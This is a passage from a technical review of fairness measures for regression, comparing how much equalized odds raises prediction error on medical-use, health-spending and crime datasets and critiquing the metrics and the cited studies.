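Even without true zeros, a few cases can dominate the average. If the groups are equally large, raising one estimated probability from 0.9990 to 0.9999 raises that case's ratio from 999 to 9,999. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) reports a score of 79.78 for a ridge regression on the crime data, using the version of the ratio that measures demographic parity. Capping the estimated probabilities at 0.99 reduced the score to 8.19,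 and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94. Mutual information is less sensitive because it takes logarithms. Raising the probability from 0.9990 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 to a case's contribution if the person does belong to the more likely group.

The choice of classifier can change which models look fairest. Almajed and colleagues trained 22 models on each of three datasets and ranked them by separation ratio, estimated with several classifiers. On the crime data, the rankings from ordinary logistic regression and from a version with a Gaussian kernel had a correlation of only 0.12. The correlation was 0.89 on law school data and −0.4 on insurance data. Even with the same pair of classifiers on the same data, results varied between experiments. On the crime data, the correlation between logistic regression and a polynomial-kernel version was −0.07 in one set of experiments and 0.69 in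 another.

They didn't test the mutual information measure, but it relies on the same kind of classifier. So a low score on either measure can mean that the model is fair or that the classifier is too weak to detect a violation.

The two measures can also disagree. When *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* applied an increasingly strong fairness penalty to crime predictions, the separation ratio reached its fair value at a weaker penalty than mutual information did. Errors in estimating the ratio must account for at least part of this disagreement. With exact probabilities, the average of r is always 1 among people in group 0 and at least 1 among people in group 1, so the overall average is 1 only if equalized odds holds. The paper's explanation is that unfairness to the two groups can cancel out in the average, but this can happen only when the probabilities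 are estimated with error.

### A version for continuous attributes

A classifier can't predict a continuous attribute such as the percentage of a community's residents who are Black. Xi and Yu replace the two classifiers with linear regressions that predict A, and assume that the errors are normally distributed with constant variance. Under these assumptions, the average logarithm simplifies to

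C = log(σ₂/σ₁) = −½ log(1 − r²),

where σ₂ is the typical error when predicting A from Y, σ₁ is the typical error when predicting it from Y and Ŷ, and r is here the partial correlation between Ŷ and A given Y. The unconstrained model in the two-input example has r² = 0.25, so C = 0.144.

The measure is easy to compute, but it contains no more information than the partial correlation. It equals the true mutual information if all three variables are jointly normal. Otherwise it can miss a violation completely, as in the dice example, where it would give the score S a perfect 0.

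Xi and Yu's description also appears to contain a slip. Their main formula correctly compares predictions of A from Y and Ŷ with predictions from Y alone, but they then define the second regression as using Ŷ alone. That version would measure sufficiency, a condition closely related to calibration, and reverse the ranking in the two-input example, with the unconstrained model scoring 0 and the best model that satisfies equalized odds scoring 0.077. In their experiments with two groups, C fell along with the other two measures of separation, so the slip is probably only in the text.

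### Kernel partial correlation

Most methods for checking conditional independence test whether a relationship exists without measuring its strength, according to Huang, Deb and Sen (2020), in *Kernel Partial Correlation Coefficient*. Their own measure, the kernel partial correlation (KPC), runs from 0 to 1 and works for attributes of almost any kind, including several at once. Lai and Guan use it to score violations of equalized odds. Applied to predictions, it is

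KPC = E[MMD²(P(Ŷ | A, Y), P(Ŷ | Y))] / E[MMD²(δ(Ŷ), P(Ŷ | Y))].

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two distributions. The numerator measures how far the distribution of predictions at a given outcome shifts when the attribute becomes known. The denominator measures how far the same distribution would shift if the prediction became known. δ(Ŷ) represents that case by putting all the probability on the prediction's actual value.

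The kernel, a function that scores how similar two predictions are, determines which differences KPC detects. With a linear kernel, the simplest kind, KPC equals the squared partial correlation when the data are jointly normal, so the table of p-values above also lists each model's KPC. With a Gaussian kernel, which Lai and Guan use in their simulations, KPC detects differences in spread as well as in averages, and it is 0 only if equalized odds holds.

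An analyst can estimate KPC without estimating densities by pairing each case with the case nearest in outcome, and also with the case nearest in outcome and attribute together. If predictions are more similar in the second kind of pair than in the first, the predictions depend on the attribute even after accounting for the outcome. Huang and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true value under weak conditions.

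Lai and Guan also use KPC as the statistic in a hypothesis test, with shuffled attributes in place of dummies. A violation raises KPC but lowers the auxiliary model's error, so the p-value should be based on the number of shuffled datasets whose KPC is at least as high as the real dataset's. Their printed formula instead counts those whose KPC is no higher, which would give the most unfair models the highest p-values. Their reported results show the opposite pattern, so they presumably used the correct count when they ran the test.

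A weakness of both KPC and normalised mutual information is that they aren't in the outcome's units. Suppose a model predicts Y for group 0 and Y + 0.01 visits for group 1. The outcome and the prediction together then reveal the group, so both measures reach their maximum of 1, although the gap is trivial. Adding random noise to the predictions would lower both scores without changing the average gap. An agency that pays by predicted visits also needs to know the difference, in visits, between the groups' average predictions at the same outcome.

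### When the p-value and the measure of size disagree

In the table of p-values, the model with A's weight cut by 90% has a p-value of 0.004 in the larger test set. The model with A's weight cut by 75% has a higher p-value, 0.006, in the smaller test set, although its squared partial correlation is more than six times as large. Ranking the models by p-value would therefore rate the less fair one as fairer.

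The order can also reverse when both models use the same test data. In the dice example, X is a health score from 1 to 6. One model uses the score S, and the other makes one prediction for people with X = 6 and another for everyone else.

| Model | Fair-dummies test with thousands of people | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| S = X + A/2 | No tendency towards low p-values | 0.20 |
| Separate prediction only for X = 6 | p-value of 0.001 | 0.06 |

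The second model fails the test because people with the same number of visits are more likely to have X = 6 in one group than in the other. But its predictions contain much less information about group than S does.

KPC and the test also disagree in Lai and Guan's results on real data. They report the test's power as the share of 100 random splits of the data in which the p-value fell below 0.05. On two datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, both with race and sex as the sensitive attributes, their unconstrained models had nearly the same KPC (0.042 on Adult and 0.046 on COMPAS), but the test rejected equalized odds in 93% of splits on Adult and only 41% on COMPAS. A likely reason is that the Adult test set had about 19,500 people and the COMPAS test set about 2,100. On a third dataset, of US incomes, the maximal-correlation penalty had a slightly lower KPC than FairICP (0.021 against 0.025) but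 a slightly higher rejection rate (82% against 80%).

Lai and Guan trust KPC more than the rejection rate on real data, because the rejection rate also depends on how well the analyst estimated the densities. That is a good reason to rank models by KPC, but the test is still useful for judging whether a small KPC is distinguishable from zero.

### What a comparable report needs

To compare the trade-offs of two fairness methods, a reader needs the RMSE and the size of the violation for both the fair model and its unconstrained baseline, all measured on the same test cases. One fair model per method is rarely enough, since one method may have a lower RMSE only because its penalty was weaker. Results at several penalty weights let the reader compare RMSE at equal violations. If the report includes p-values, it should also give the number of test cases and of dummy sets.

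Scores are also comparable only when their definitions match. For the crime data, Romano and colleagues split communities at 10% Black residents, while *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* set the threshold at 50%, so the same predictions could get quite different scores. That paper also divides mutual information by H(A | Y), which Xi and Yu's printed formula does not, so the two papers' scores are on different scales. Because the separation ratio varied so much in Almajed and colleagues' experiments, a report should name the classifier or kernel used for each score and check whether a second one ranks the models in the same order.

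## What does equalized odds cost when predicting medical use?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Romano and colleagues, who estimated how much medical care 15,656 Americans used. Judging by the range of the plotted results, training towards equalized odds raised RMSE by at most about 10%, and probably by less.

### What the models predict

The data come from the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), run by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. According to the documentation of *Fair Dummies*, the code for the experiment, the data are the survey's panel 21, prepared with IBM's AIF360 toolkit. The outcome is medical use rather than expenditure. AIF360 calculates it by adding up each person's office visits, hospital outpatient visits, emergency room visits, nights in hospital and home health visits during the year, so a night in hospital counts the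 same as a trip to the family doctor. The totals are very uneven, with an average of roughly 10 that only about 17% of people reach.

The models use 138 features, including age, marital status, poverty, health and physical limitations. These amount to fewer than 138 separate pieces of information about each person, because a question with five possible answers becomes five yes-or-no features. The features and the visits come from the same year's survey file, so the models estimate current use, whereas Medicare's formula forecasts costs in a later year.

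Sources disagree about which racial group is larger. Romano and colleagues count 9,640 white and 6,016 non-white people. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) and *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) reverse these numbers. Swapping the labels would not change the overall RMSE or the test for equalized odds, but it would change which group a result appears to favour. For example, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) repeats a 2019 finding that a neural network tends to predict higher use for non-white people. Yet in AIF360's data from an earlier panel, non-white people were 14 percentage points less likely than white people to be heavy users.

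### What an RMSE of 0.9 means

The experiment's RMSEs are around 0.9, far too low for a model that predicts visits directly. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a standard method to build ranges that contained 90% of people's actual use in MEPS, and those ranges were 32 units wide on average.

The model probably predicted medical use on a log scale, which would explain the RMSE of about 0.9. In a 2019 paper, Romano and colleagues used the same 15,656 people and predicted log(1 + use) to reduce the influence of very heavy users. But the 2020 paper doesn't state its scale, and rescaling the outcome to a variance of 1 would also give that RMSE if the model's R² were about 0.2.

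On a log scale, RMSE measures proportional errors. If a model predicts 5 visits and has an RMSE of 0.88, an actual outcome one RMSE away would be 1.5 or 13.5 visits. With an RMSE of 0.97, it would be 1.3 or 14.8 visits. Even the baseline predicts individual use imprecisely, and this increase in RMSE makes the predictions only a little worse.

The log scale also changes how much each error counts. Predicting no visits for someone who makes 1 counts as much as predicting 9 for someone who makes 19, because 1 + use is off by a factor of two in both cases. An agency that pays by the visit would care far more about the second error, and a small rise in RMSE on the log scale could correspond to a larger rise when errors are measured in visits.

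Converting the predictions back to visits also underestimates average use. Suppose two people have identical features, and one makes no visits while the other makes 8. The best prediction on the log scale is the average of log 1 and log 9, which converts back to 2 visits, but the two people average 4. An agency that used these predictions to budget for the two people would set aside half of what it needed.

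Converting log predictions back to numbers of visits doesn't change whether a model satisfies equalized odds, because each number of visits has exactly one logarithm.

### The experiment on MEPS

Romano and colleagues trained eight models, four linear and four neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. Each type had an unconstrained baseline and three versions trained towards equalized odds, one each with adversarial debiasing, the maximal-correlation penalty (HGR) and fair dummies. None of the models used race as a feature.

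For each model, they split the data at random 20 times. Each split had about 9,400 people for training, 3,100 for fitting the auxiliary model in the fair-dummies test, and 3,100 for measuring RMSE and the p-value.

| | Unconstrained baselines | Models trained towards equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Lowest for each type of model | Slightly higher, with similar results for all three methods and fair dummies a little ahead |
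| p-values across the 20 splits | Small | Spread between 0 and 1 |

Romano and colleagues present the RMSEs in a plot instead of a table. Its axis is marked from 0.88 to 0.97, an increase of about 10%. That range also covers differences between linear models and neural networks and between random splits, so the average increase for any one method should be less than 10%. Romano and colleagues describe the fair models as "slightly worse".

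The p-values suggest that training removed much of the violation the test can detect. With 3,100 people, the test is fairly sensitive, though not to differences in spread.

The reported increase also leaves out any accuracy lost by withholding race, because the baselines don't use race. A baseline that used race could be more accurate, but so could a fair model that used it.

It is also unclear how useful the fair models' predictions are, because the paper doesn't report the RMSE of a constant prediction. If that were about 1, even the best models in the plot would be only a little more accurate than predicting the average for everyone.

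### A conflicting account of the trade-off

A conference reviewer of Romano and colleagues' paper pointed out that p-values don't measure the size of a violation, and asked for results at different settings. The published paper includes a comparison for MEPS that is not in the June 2020 preprint. This comparison varies λ, the weight of the fairness penalty, for the neural network trained with fair dummies, again over 20 splits, but it still measures fairness only by p-value.

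The paper also contradicts itself about the result. It states that a higher λ "reduces the RMSE of the trained model, as expected", but its discussion cites the same figure to illustrate how equalized odds can reduce predictive performance.

The first statement is probably a slip. Raising λ shifts weight from squared error to fairness, so if training finds the best model at each setting, a higher λ can't lower the error on the training data. If it did, swapping the two models would improve the training objective for at least one of the two settings. A penalty can still reduce error on new data by preventing overfitting, but if that happened here, it would be odd that the fair neural networks did slightly worse than their baseline in the main experiment.

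The p-values are less puzzling. They rose with λ, and the test detected violations when λ was small.

### Tuning may make the cost look smaller

Romano and colleagues tuned each method on the entire dataset, so their results are somewhat optimistic, even though they used different splits for the final comparison.

They argue that the comparison is still meaningful because they tuned every method in the same way. That defence is reasonable for comparisons among the fair methods, but weaker for comparisons with the baselines. The listed settings allow only 16 combinations for a baseline, compared with 288 for the maximal-correlation penalty, 540 for fair dummies and 1,800 for adversarial debiasing. A wider search is more likely to find settings that happen to suit the data, so the reported gap may be slightly too small. This effect is unlikely to be large, because the data cover more than 15,000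 people and the models are fairly simple.

### Fairness when predicting spending in dollars

Health economists have studied a different fairness problem, using a formula much closer to the one Medicare uses. *Fair regression for health care spending* (Zink and Rose, 2020) used age, sex and 62 diagnosed conditions from 2015 to predict total spending in 2016 for a random sample of 100,000 people with private insurance. Average spending was $6,651, but the median was $1,511.

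Zink and Rose focused on people with mental health or substance use disorders, who made up 13.8% of the sample and spent $11,520 on average, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Formulas like this one set payments to insurers. If a formula predicts too little spending for a group, insurers lose money on its members and have a reason to design plans that deter them from enrolling. Zink and Rose therefore measure fairness by net compensation, the average of Ŷ − Y within a group. A value of zero means payments match the group's spending on average.

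Under ordinary least squares, the standard regression method, payments for people with these disorders were $1,872 too low per person. The table shows the results when Zink and Rose added different constraints and penalties. The last column gives the RMSE calculated from their R² values.

| Method | Net compensation, people with disorders | Net compensation, everyone else | R² | Approximate rise in RMSE |
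|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | −$1,872 | $293 | 12.9% | – |
| Penalty on the difference between groups' average errors | −$1,208 | $188 | 12.8% | 0.1% |
| Constraint allowing part of the original underpayment | −$411 | $62 | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| Penalty on underpayment | −$232 | $34 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Constraint on the group's average, or on the covariance of group and error | −$46 | $4 | 12.4% | 0.3% |

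The strictest constraints removed 98% of the underpayment and raised RMSE by only about 0.3%. As in the two-input example, the loss in accuracy grew roughly with the square of the share of underpayment removed. Removing 78% of the underpayment lowered R² by 0.3 percentage points, and removing 98% lowered it by 0.5.

These results depend on choosing the right method and setting. The penalty on underpayment isn't squared, so it still favors higher predictions for the group after the underpayment is gone. When Zink and Rose tripled its weight, R² fell to 9% and the formula overpaid for people with disorders. In their simulations, the two constraints that did best on the real data often performed poorly when the regression had the wrong form.

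An average error of zero for a group can also hide errors within it. The coefficient for schizophrenia had the largest relative change, rising by 180%. In the data used to fit the formula, ordinary least squares already predicts average spending correctly for people with each condition the formula includes. The higher coefficient therefore probably results in overpayment for people with schizophrenia, which offsets underpayment for people whose disorders the formula leaves out.

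### Why correct payments can violate equalized odds

Net compensation compares predicted with actual spending across a whole group, while equalized odds compares predictions between groups for people with the same actual spending. The most accurate prediction that uses group membership has zero net compensation in each group, because it gets every group's average right. Zink and Rose's constraints reduce R² only because they correct the group's average without using membership as a feature. Adding membership would be simpler, but Zink and Rose note that such variables may be unavailable or may encourage too much or too little treatment.

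The same prediction usually violates equalized odds. A rough calculation with Zink and Rose's figures shows how much the two criteria can differ. Suppose that the average prediction rises linearly with actual spending, and that people given a certain prediction spend that amount on average. The slope of the line then equals R². With an R² of 12.9%, people who spend $1,000 more than average are predicted, on average, to spend only $129 more.

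Equalized odds requires this line to be the same for both groups. People with mental health or substance use disorders spend $4,869 more than the overall average, so their predictions would average only

$6,651 + 0.129 × $4,869 = $7,279.

This is $4,241 less than they actually spend, more than twice the underpayment under ordinary least squares. A less accurate model would lead to an even larger underpayment.

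Correcting the underpayment moves the model further from equalized odds. Under the same assumption, ordinary least squares predicts roughly $3,000 more for a person with one of these disorders than for someone else with the same actual spending. The strictest constraints increase this difference to roughly $5,000. These dollar amounts are only illustrative, because real spending is too skewed for a straight line to fit well. But the conflict would remain with any weak model if the groups spend very different amounts.

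RMSE would barely reflect the conflict. Predicting the average for everyone satisfies equalized odds, and with a baseline R² of 12.9%, it would raise RMSE by only 7%, so the best model that satisfies equalized odds can't raise it by more than that. An agency that looked only at RMSE might conclude that equalized odds hardly reduces accuracy, even if it left insurers thousands of dollars short for each person with a disorder.

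The better criterion depends on how the agency uses the prediction. If it pays insurers for large numbers of people, average underpayment is the more urgent problem. Equalized odds is more relevant if the prediction determines what an individual receives and people who use the same amount of care ought to receive the same. Zink and Rose reject another option, equal average predictions for the two groups, as unfair to both because the groups' costs differ.

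### Later studies of health care

Few later studies measure how much equalized odds raises the error of predictions of medical use or spending. Work on MEPS in 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed other questions. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) analyses the causes of racial differences in spending, using dollar figures from 2009. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* does predict medical use, but its goal is to make ranges of likely outcomes equally reliable for each race.

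The closest later work on MEPS is by Wang and colleagues, who also predict ranges instead of single values. They require coverage, the share of people whose actual use falls within their predicted range, to be the same across races for people with similar actual use. To measure violations, they divide people into 20 bins by actual use and average the racial gap in coverage across the bins.

| Method | Average racial gap in coverage | Average width of range |
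|---|---|---|
| Standard ranges | 6.5 points | 32.1 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, with continuous ranges | 3.0 points | 24.0 |
| Same distribution of range limits for each race | 0.9 points | 36.6 |
| Same target coverage at every level of use | 5.3 points | 160.7 |

Wang and colleagues' method halved the gap and made the ranges 25% narrower, but this doesn't mean that equalized odds would improve accuracy. The method also narrows the ranges by letting coverage vary between levels of use, which has nothing to do with race. It adjusts the ranges around a model's output without retraining the model, so the underlying predictions can still violate equalized odds. The smallest gap came with ranges 14% wider than the standard ones.

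*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to equalized odds, but for a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers predicted which of 67,901 high-risk patients would develop end-stage kidney disease, without using race or ethnicity as features. Their fairness penalty reduces differences in the true positive rate between white patients and Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients. The penalty doesn't constrain false positive rates, so it covers half of equalized odds.

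With the best-balanced penalties, the average shortfall in the true positive rate fell from 7 percentage points to 1, and accuracy stayed at 95%. For Asian patients, the smallest of the three groups, the shortfall fell from 15 points to 10.

The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the fairness constraint did not make predictions worse. Only 2,817 of the patients developed the disease, so predicting that nobody would develop it would be 96% accurate. One comparison method reached 96% accuracy with no measured shortfall for any group, but it identified only 14% of the patients who developed the disease, compared with 38% for the unconstrained model. Nakamoto and colleagues' model identified 39%, which is better evidence.

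## What does equalized odds cost when predicting violent crime rates?

On the standard dataset of US crime rates, training towards equalized odds has raised RMSE by about 7% to 13% when the sensitive attribute was a single racial measure, such as the share of Black residents. RMSE rose by 11% to 35% when researchers protected several racial groups at once. None of these models satisfied equalized odds exactly.

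### Communities and Crime

The Communities and Crime dataset has one row for each of 1,994 US communities. According to Lai and Guan, it combines social and economic figures from the 1990 census with a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995. The experiments therefore test methods on data three decades old, and their predictions have no direct bearing on policing today.

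The outcome is the number of violent crimes per person, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An RMSE of 0.14 therefore means a typical error of about 14% of the scale, but it doesn't translate directly into a number of crimes. It is more useful to compare the RMSE with the outcome's standard deviation of about 0.23, which is the RMSE of predicting the average crime rate for every community.

The data record race as percentages of each community's population, which researchers have turned into a sensitive attribute in different ways. Romano and colleagues use race to place each community in one of two groups. In some experiments, Xi and Yu divide communities by whether white residents dominate, and in others they keep the percentages. In *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, Komiyama and Shimao (2017) report average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 for their two groups. That gap of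 0.22 is almost one standard deviation, and fairness conditions tend to reduce accuracy more when outcomes differ this much between groups.

### Reweighted linear models

The most informative recent results come from the 2025 paper on FairReweighing, the method that gives rare combinations of group and outcome more weight in training. Xi and Yu trained linear regressions with 119 features on half the communities, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They estimated the weights in two ways, by counting neighbours and with a Gaussian kernel.

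The table shows their results for two racial groups. The RMSE column gives the square root of the published MSE, and the next column gives the rise in RMSE, calculated from R².

| Method | MSE | R² | RMSE | Rise in RMSE, from R² | Separation ratio (1 is fair) | Mutual information (0 is fair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.020 | 0.626 | 0.141 | – | 1.579 | 0.191 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 0.024 | 0.562 | 0.155 | 8% | 1.099 | 0.022 |
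| FairReweighing, kernel | 0.023 | 0.567 | 0.152 | 8% | 1.105 | 0.023 |
| Individual fairness penalty | 0.024 | 0.553 | 0.155 | 9% | 1.130 | 0.043 |
| Demographic parity constraint | 0.024 | 0.548 | 0.155 | 10% | 1.134 | 0.046 |
| Pairwise fairness constraint | 0.029 | 0.474 | 0.170 | 19% | 1.166 | 0.065 |

Judging by the MSEs, FairReweighing raised RMSE by 7% to 10%. But the MSEs are rounded to three decimal places, so the actual rise could be anywhere from 5% to 12%. The R² values give a more precise estimate of about 8% for both versions. They can be used to compare errors because 1 − R² is the MSE divided by the outcome's variance, which is the same for all the models.

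FairReweighing removed 88% of the measured mutual information between prediction and group at a given crime rate. An unconstrained model improves on the constant prediction by about 0.09, and the reweighted models kept 85% to 89% of that improvement.

Xi and Yu chose the kernel width that did best on their fairness measure, not the one with the lowest prediction error. Another width might have reduced accuracy less but left a larger violation of equalized odds.

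The three rival methods were less accurate than the kernel version of FairReweighing and left about two to three times as much mutual information. But as Xi and Yu acknowledge, none of the three were designed for equalized odds, so this is weaker evidence for FairReweighing than it looks. The individual fairness penalty comes from Berk and colleagues, and the demographic parity constraint comes from Agarwal and colleagues. The pairwise constraint requires a model to rank two cases in the right order about equally often across groups.

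### Racial composition as a percentage

Xi and Yu repeated the comparison with the percentage of Black residents as a continuous attribute. Their measure here, C, depends only on the partial correlation between the prediction and the attribute at a given crime rate, so the table shows that correlation, calculated from C.

| Method | R² | Rise in RMSE, from R² | C | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
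| Unconstrained | 0.632 | – | 0.205 | 0.58 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 0.532 | 13% | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| FairReweighing, kernel | 0.538 | 12% | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| Individual fairness penalty | 0.553 | 10% | 0.055 | 0.32 |
| Demographic parity constraint | 0.548 | 11% | 0.048 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise fairness constraint | 0.474 | 20% | 0.077 | 0.38 |

A partial correlation of 0.58 is a severe violation of equalized odds. Among communities with the same crime rate, the unconstrained model's predictions differ clearly depending on how many Black people live there. FairReweighing reduced the correlation to about 0.15 but raised RMSE more than it did with two groups.

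FairReweighing no longer beats all the other methods on both accuracy and equalized odds violation. Berk and colleagues' penalty and the demographic parity constraint gave slightly more accurate models with larger violations. Xi and Yu report only one setting for each method, so it isn't clear which would be most accurate at the same level of violation. The other methods also have exactly the same MSE and R² as in the experiment with two groups, which suggests that Xi and Yu trained them once, on the two groups, and reused those predictions when measuring violations against the percentage. If so, only FairReweighing was trained on the full range of percentages.

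In a third experiment, Xi and Yu protected the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents together. The version that counts neighbours raised RMSE by about 14%, and the kernel version raised it by about 18%. The partial correlation between the predictions and the percentage of Black residents fell from 0.57 to 0.31 with the neighbour version and to 0.21 with the kernel version. The results for white residents were similar. The percentage of Asian residents had a partial correlation of only about 0.06 with the unconstrained predictions, so there was almost nothing to correct.

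Protecting three percentages therefore reduced accuracy more than protecting one, and removed less of the equalized odds violation. A likely reason is that the method must estimate how common each combination of three percentages and a crime rate is from only about 1,000 training communities, and most combinations have few close neighbours in the data.

### Neural networks and several groups

Lai and Guan trained neural networks with FairICP, fair dummies and the maximal-correlation penalty (HGR), which all target equalized odds. They left the sensitive percentages out of the features. They chose each method's penalty weight so that the remaining violations of equalized odds, measured by the kernel partial correlation (KPC), would be similar across methods. The results are averages over 100 random splits, each with 60% of the communities for training and 40% for testing.

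| Sensitive attributes | Method | MSE | Rise in RMSE | KPC | Splits in which a test rejected equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Unconstrained | 0.340 | – | 0.130 | 68% |
| Black | FairICP | 0.386 | 7% | 0.016 | 10% |
| Black | HGR | 0.386 | 7% | 0.026 | 16% |
| Black | Fair dummies | 0.402 | 9% | 0.023 | 17% |
| Black, Hispanic, Asian | Unconstrained | 0.340 | – | 0.259 | 100% |
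| Black, Hispanic, Asian | FairICP | 0.418 | 11% | 0.054 | 37% |
| Black, Hispanic, Asian | HGR | 0.596 | 32% | 0.068 | 48% |
| Black, Hispanic, Asian | Fair dummies | 0.621 | 35% | 0.058 | 37% |

Lai and Guan's MSEs are much higher than Xi and Yu's because the outcome is on a different scale. On the scale from 0 to 1, even a constant prediction has an MSE of only about 0.05. If Lai and Guan rescaled the outcome to a variance of 1, as is common, their baseline has an R² of 0.66, close to Xi and Yu's. Rescaling doesn't change the percentage rise in RMSE.

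For a single percentage, the three methods lose about the same amount of predictive accuracy, and their results agree well with Xi and Yu's for two groups. The agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different models, training methods and measures of the violation.

With three percentages, the choice of method mattered far more. FairICP raised RMSE by 11%, while fair dummies and the HGR penalty raised it by about a third and still violated equalized odds by a similar or larger amount. Those two methods are poorly suited to handling several attributes at once, so much of their extra error comes from the training method rather than from equalized odds itself.

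The gap may still be somewhat exaggerated. Lai and Guan tried only nine penalty weights for each method, and for HGR each of the highest weights was double the one before. If one weight left too large a violation, the next might have reduced it more than necessary, adding error that a weight in between would have avoided.

With roughly 800 test communities, passing the hypothesis test in the last column is weak evidence of fairness. The unconstrained model passed in about a third of the splits, even though its KPC for the percentage of Black residents was eight times FairICP's.

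### Earlier experiments

The increase in error is harder to express as a percentage for the 2020 experiment by Romano and colleagues. They trained the same eight kinds of linear model and neural network as for medical use, without race as a feature, and plotted the RMSEs from 20 random splits. The axis for the crime data is marked from 0.14 to 0.20, so the largest marked value is 43% above the smallest. That range includes differences between types of model and between splits, so the average increase in RMSE from fairness must be smaller. They describe the fair models' RMSEs as slightly worse than the baselines', and the lower end of the axis matches Xi and Yu's baseline of 0.141.

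In Romano and colleagues' results, the baselines had low p-values, while the fair models' p-values ranged from 0 to 1. This shows the fairness training had an effect, but each test set had only about 400 communities. Lai and Guan's later experiments with the same methods are more informative because they report the size of the remaining violation.

Tang and Zhang used the crime data to test whether random predictions help in practice. They trained linear models and neural networks to predict crime while penalising dependence on the percentage of Black residents, and gave half of the models a random number as an extra input. They ran the experiment with and without that percentage as a feature, because an agency may not have it when making predictions.

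Among the neural networks that used the percentage as a feature, the randomised ones tended to have higher p-values than the deterministic ones. Randomising the linear models only adds noise, and it did not raise their p-values in the same way. The deterministic networks also passed the test more often than they had on simulated data, where they almost always failed. The test sets again had only about 400 communities, so some models may have passed because the test was weak.

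Tang and Zhang show the errors for the crime data only in plots, so it is difficult to quantify how much randomising reduces accuracy. The experiment supports their claim that randomness can make a flexible model fairer, but it doesn't show that the gain would be worth treating identical communities differently.

*A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* addressed the problem that law or ethics may prevent an agency from collecting much data on race. The experiment took a neural network already trained to predict crime and trained it for just five more steps with a fairness penalty, using ten cases labelled with the sensitive attribute. The paper concludes that a few labelled cases can be enough to enforce fairness. An agency would still need a much larger labelled sample to check the result, because ten communities are too few to measure a violation reliably.

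### Demographic parity on the same data

Demographic parity should cost more than equalized odds on this dataset because crime rates differ so much between the groups.

Agarwal and colleagues developed an algorithm that minimises prediction error while limiting how far each group may depart from parity. The analyst sets how much the share of a group's predictions at or above any cut-off may differ from the overall share. Suppose 30% of all communities have a predicted crime rate of at least 0.4. With a limit of 5 percentage points, that share must be between 25% and 35% in each group. The final predictor chooses at random among several trained models, which allows a better balance between error and parity than a single model would.

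Agarwal and colleagues found a larger trade-off between accuracy and parity on Communities and Crime than on their other datasets. They recommend investigating the data when this happens. The best response might be to collect less biased data or add better features, and in some cases to avoid an algorithmic solution.

Komiyama and Shimao pursue a similar goal with a simpler method, adapted from two-stage least squares, a technique in economics. The first stage predicts each feature from the sensitive attribute and keeps only the part that can't be predicted from the attribute. The second stage predicts the outcome from what remains.

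In the two-input example from earlier, the survey estimate X1 rises on average by 0.5 for each unit of A. The first stage therefore replaces X1 with X1 − 0.5A, and the second stage gives this remainder a weight of 3/7. The result is the best predictor under demographic parity, which raised RMSE by 26%. On other data, the predictions may still depend on the sensitive attribute, because the method removes only its linear relationship with the features. The method also requires the sensitive attribute at prediction time.

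Komiyama and Shimao let the analyst exempt features that justify different predictions. For example, women in the Adult dataset earn less than men on average but also work fewer hours, so a model that equalised total pay would give men less per hour. Exempting hours worked avoids this. An agency predicting crime could likewise exempt a feature such as unemployment, which would reduce the loss of accuracy but allow predictions to differ between groups wherever unemployment did. Deciding which features to exempt is difficult, since unemployment may itself reflect discrimination.

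The two average crime rates, 0.35 and 0.13, allow a rough estimate of the price of full parity. Wang, Zhang and Wong's formula multiplies the groups' population shares by the average squared gap between their predictions. If the groups are equally large and an unconstrained model gets both averages right, parity adds at least

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.22² = 0.0121

to the MSE. Starting from Xi and Yu's baseline of 0.020, this would raise RMSE from 0.141 to 0.179, or 27%. With a 70–30 split, the rise would be about 23%.

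These figures are close to those in the two-input example, where equalized odds raised RMSE by 8% and demographic parity raised it by 26%. The match is partly explained by similarities between the two cases. With groups of equal size, a gap of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.23 imply a correlation of about 0.48 between group and crime rate, compared with 0.5 in the example. The baselines also have similar R² values, 0.63 and 0.57. The crime data are neither linear nor normal, so the close match is also partly luck, but it suggests that the measured losses in accuracy from equalized odds are plausible.

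Given this estimate, it also seems odd that Xi and Yu's model with a demographic parity constraint had an RMSE only about 10% above the baseline. Unless their two groups have much more similar crime rates than Komiyama and Shimao's, the constraint probably still allowed a large gap between the groups' predictions, so the result doesn't show how much full parity would increase the error.

### Setting the price in advance

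An agency could instead decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose, then find out how much fairer its model could be within that limit. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) searched the models whose loss was within 1%, 5% or 10% of the lowest achievable for the one with the smallest disparity between groups.

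The two-input example shows why accepting a slightly higher MSE can be worthwhile. If the agency accepts an MSE 1% above the minimum, it can remove about 24% of the original weight on A. At 5% above the minimum it can remove 55%, and at 10% it can remove 77%. Removing all of the weight requires an MSE 16.7% above the minimum.

Even the 10% limit on the increase in MSE would allow RMSE to rise by only about 5%. For Xi and Yu's baseline, the limit would be an MSE of 0.022, and all of the fair models in their comparison exceeded it.

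### Why the costs differ between studies

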